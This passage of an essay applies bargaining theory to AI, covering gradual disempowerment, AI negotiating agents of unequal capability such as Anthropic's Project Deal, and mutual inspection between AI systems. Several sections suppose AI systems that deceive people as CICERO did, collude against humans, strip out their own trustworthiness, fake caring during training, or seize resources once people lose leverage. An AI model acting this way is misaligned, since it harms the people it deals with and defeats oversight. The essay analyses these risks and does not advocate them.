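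People could lose their bargaining power even if AI never attacks them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that need weakens, and so do more explicit means of control such as voting and consumer choice.

The landowner in the earlier example kept her word to her labourers only because they could slow down the harvest. If machines can harvest the crop instead, she does better to hire guards and break her word, even if the machines have no desires of their own.

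*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, compares the danger with that in states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens than one that taxes their wages, and a government funded by AI revenue might have equally little. The paper exaggerates when it says that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both governments spend heavily on their citizens. But this spending fits the bargaining account, because rulers have reason to buy off people who might revolt, and rulers with automated police would have less reason to do so. The paper therefore calls for the tax to be in place before governments lose their incentive to pass it.

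*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and identifies an assumption they share, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong. If AI damaged the economies that supply its chips and electricity, progress might stall and people might keep some leverage. That would slow their loss of bargaining power, but it wouldn't make their labour more valuable to a system that could replace it.

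On a mutual-advantage view, people are owed less as they lose bargaining power. Humans dealing with a much more powerful AI would still suffer and make plans, but they would be like Hume's weak creatures, to whom he thought we would owe gentleness but not justice. Even that gentleness depended on sympathy, which an AI system may not have.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems as long as humans are stronger. Salib and Goldstein count it as an advantage that their proposal doesn't depend on whether a system is conscious. But their safety argument supports granting rights to a dangerous system that feels nothing, and gives humans no reason to grant them to one that suffers but is easy to switch off.

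### Negotiators of unequal skill

AI can also shift bargaining power between people, by giving some of them better negotiators. Nash's symmetry axiom assumed equal skill. Economists often drop it and maximize

(v₁ − d₁)^a × (v₂ − d₂)^(1 − a)

where a, a number between 0 and 1, represents the first party's skill or patience. If Ann and Ben are dividing ten units and both get nothing without a deal, an agent that gives Ann an a of 0.7 gets her 7 units. She needed a fallback of 4 to get as much from Nash's own solution.

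Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents of unequal ability trade people's real belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without further human input. In two of the four versions of the market, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees exchanged goods from only one market, an all-Opus one, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

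In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus each completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. These were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and they might have looked more closely at a deal over a salary or a house. Still,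 someone who doesn't realize her terms are poor won't know to protect herself by holding out for better ones.

In simulated negotiations, the more capable model usually gets the better deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which models consumer sales, larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over supply contracts. Among models from the same developer, the more capable one got more in either role, mainly because it was willing to hold out longer. Differences in capability had an effect of about 17 percentage points, compared with about 40 for differences in patience. Pairing unequal models did not significantly reduce the total gains, but the weaker model got less of them. When the models came from different developers, the more capable one did not always get the better deal.

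A strong position also helps only if the agent uses it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate the sale of a house from strong and weak positions. One weak buyer had young children, an impatient wife, no other houses to consider and a limit of $235,000. In one version, some models settled on about $225,000 regardless of their position, and GPT-4o-mini did poorly as a seller even when it had the advantage. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may make better use of a strong position.

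*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats results of this kind as early evidence that people with weaker agents will predictably lose, though it adds that agents could help people stand up to online platforms, which already have great power over them. It discusses two proposed remedies: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. People with weaker agents would welcome the credentials, but owners of the strongest agents profit from unequal matches, so mutual advantage gives them little reason to agree.

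### Systems that can inspect one another

Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements requires people to be translucent, meaning that others can often tell who is trustworthy. AI systems might meet this condition better than people if they could examine one another's workings. Suppose they recognized trustworthy partners 95 per cent of the time and were deceived by cheats 1 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, being trustworthy would be advantageous once just over 1 per cent of systems were trustworthy, compared with 20 per cent in the earlier example. Examining a system helps only if the inspector can work out how it will behave, which is much harder than reading its code.

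Humans would be at a disadvantage here. Salib and Goldstein mention CICERO, an AI system that drew human players of the board game Diplomacy into alliances and then broke them. Suppose people always keep fair agreements, trust an honest system 90 per cent of the time and trust a dishonest one 60 per cent of the time. With the same payoffs, an honest system gains an average of 0.30 over mutual defection, and a dishonest one gains 0.40. An honest system does better only if people trust dishonest systems less than 45 per cent of the time.

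People could use one AI system to inspect another, but they would first have to know that the inspector was honest. They would also need to make promises that the AI could believe. A government can give an AI system legal rights, but it can also repeal them, and the system may expect it to do so when repeal would benefit the government.

Even a perfect test for whether an AI system is a constrained maximizer would not guarantee that it would bargain with people. A constrained maximizer still rejects deals that leave it worse off than no deal, so a system that could do better by taking what it wanted could pass the test and refuse to deal. Systems that trusted one another could also combine against people, which would further improve what they could get without a deal.

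### Keeping terms whatever one's power

All these arguments concern a system that keeps the terms of a bargain because it gains by doing so. Developers could instead try to build one that respects certain terms however strong it becomes. The two might behave identically while humans can still switch them off. If each could later get a payoff of 5 on its own in the payoff model, only the second would keep the ban on harm.

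The second system needs a reason to comply even when compliance no longer benefits it, and self-interest can't provide one. Gauthier's case for being trustworthy doesn't help, because it assumes the agent needs partners. A system that no longer needed any, and could alter itself, would have reason to remove its disposition to be trustworthy. It would have to care about keeping the terms for their own sake, like someone for whom breaking her word is the worst possible outcome. Cano's worry also applies here. Training might instead produce a system that only acts as if it cared, so developers would need evidence beyond good behaviour.

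People might still have a prudential reason to build such a system. While nobody knows who will control the strongest AI, each person could gain from an agreement that all powerful systems must respect everyone's basic interests. This would be a bargain among people, with the AI as its subject rather than a party to it. A company confident of winning the race would have less reason to sign, so the agreement should be easier to reach early. People who care what happens to those without leverage have a reason to build the system even if no such agreement is possible.

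The system's designers would also have to choose the terms of the bargain. A system with a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 per cent of resources would leave people with about 1.5 per cent if it worked out what people and AI would agree to from their actual positions. If its designers told it to imagine the two sides as equally strong, people would get half.
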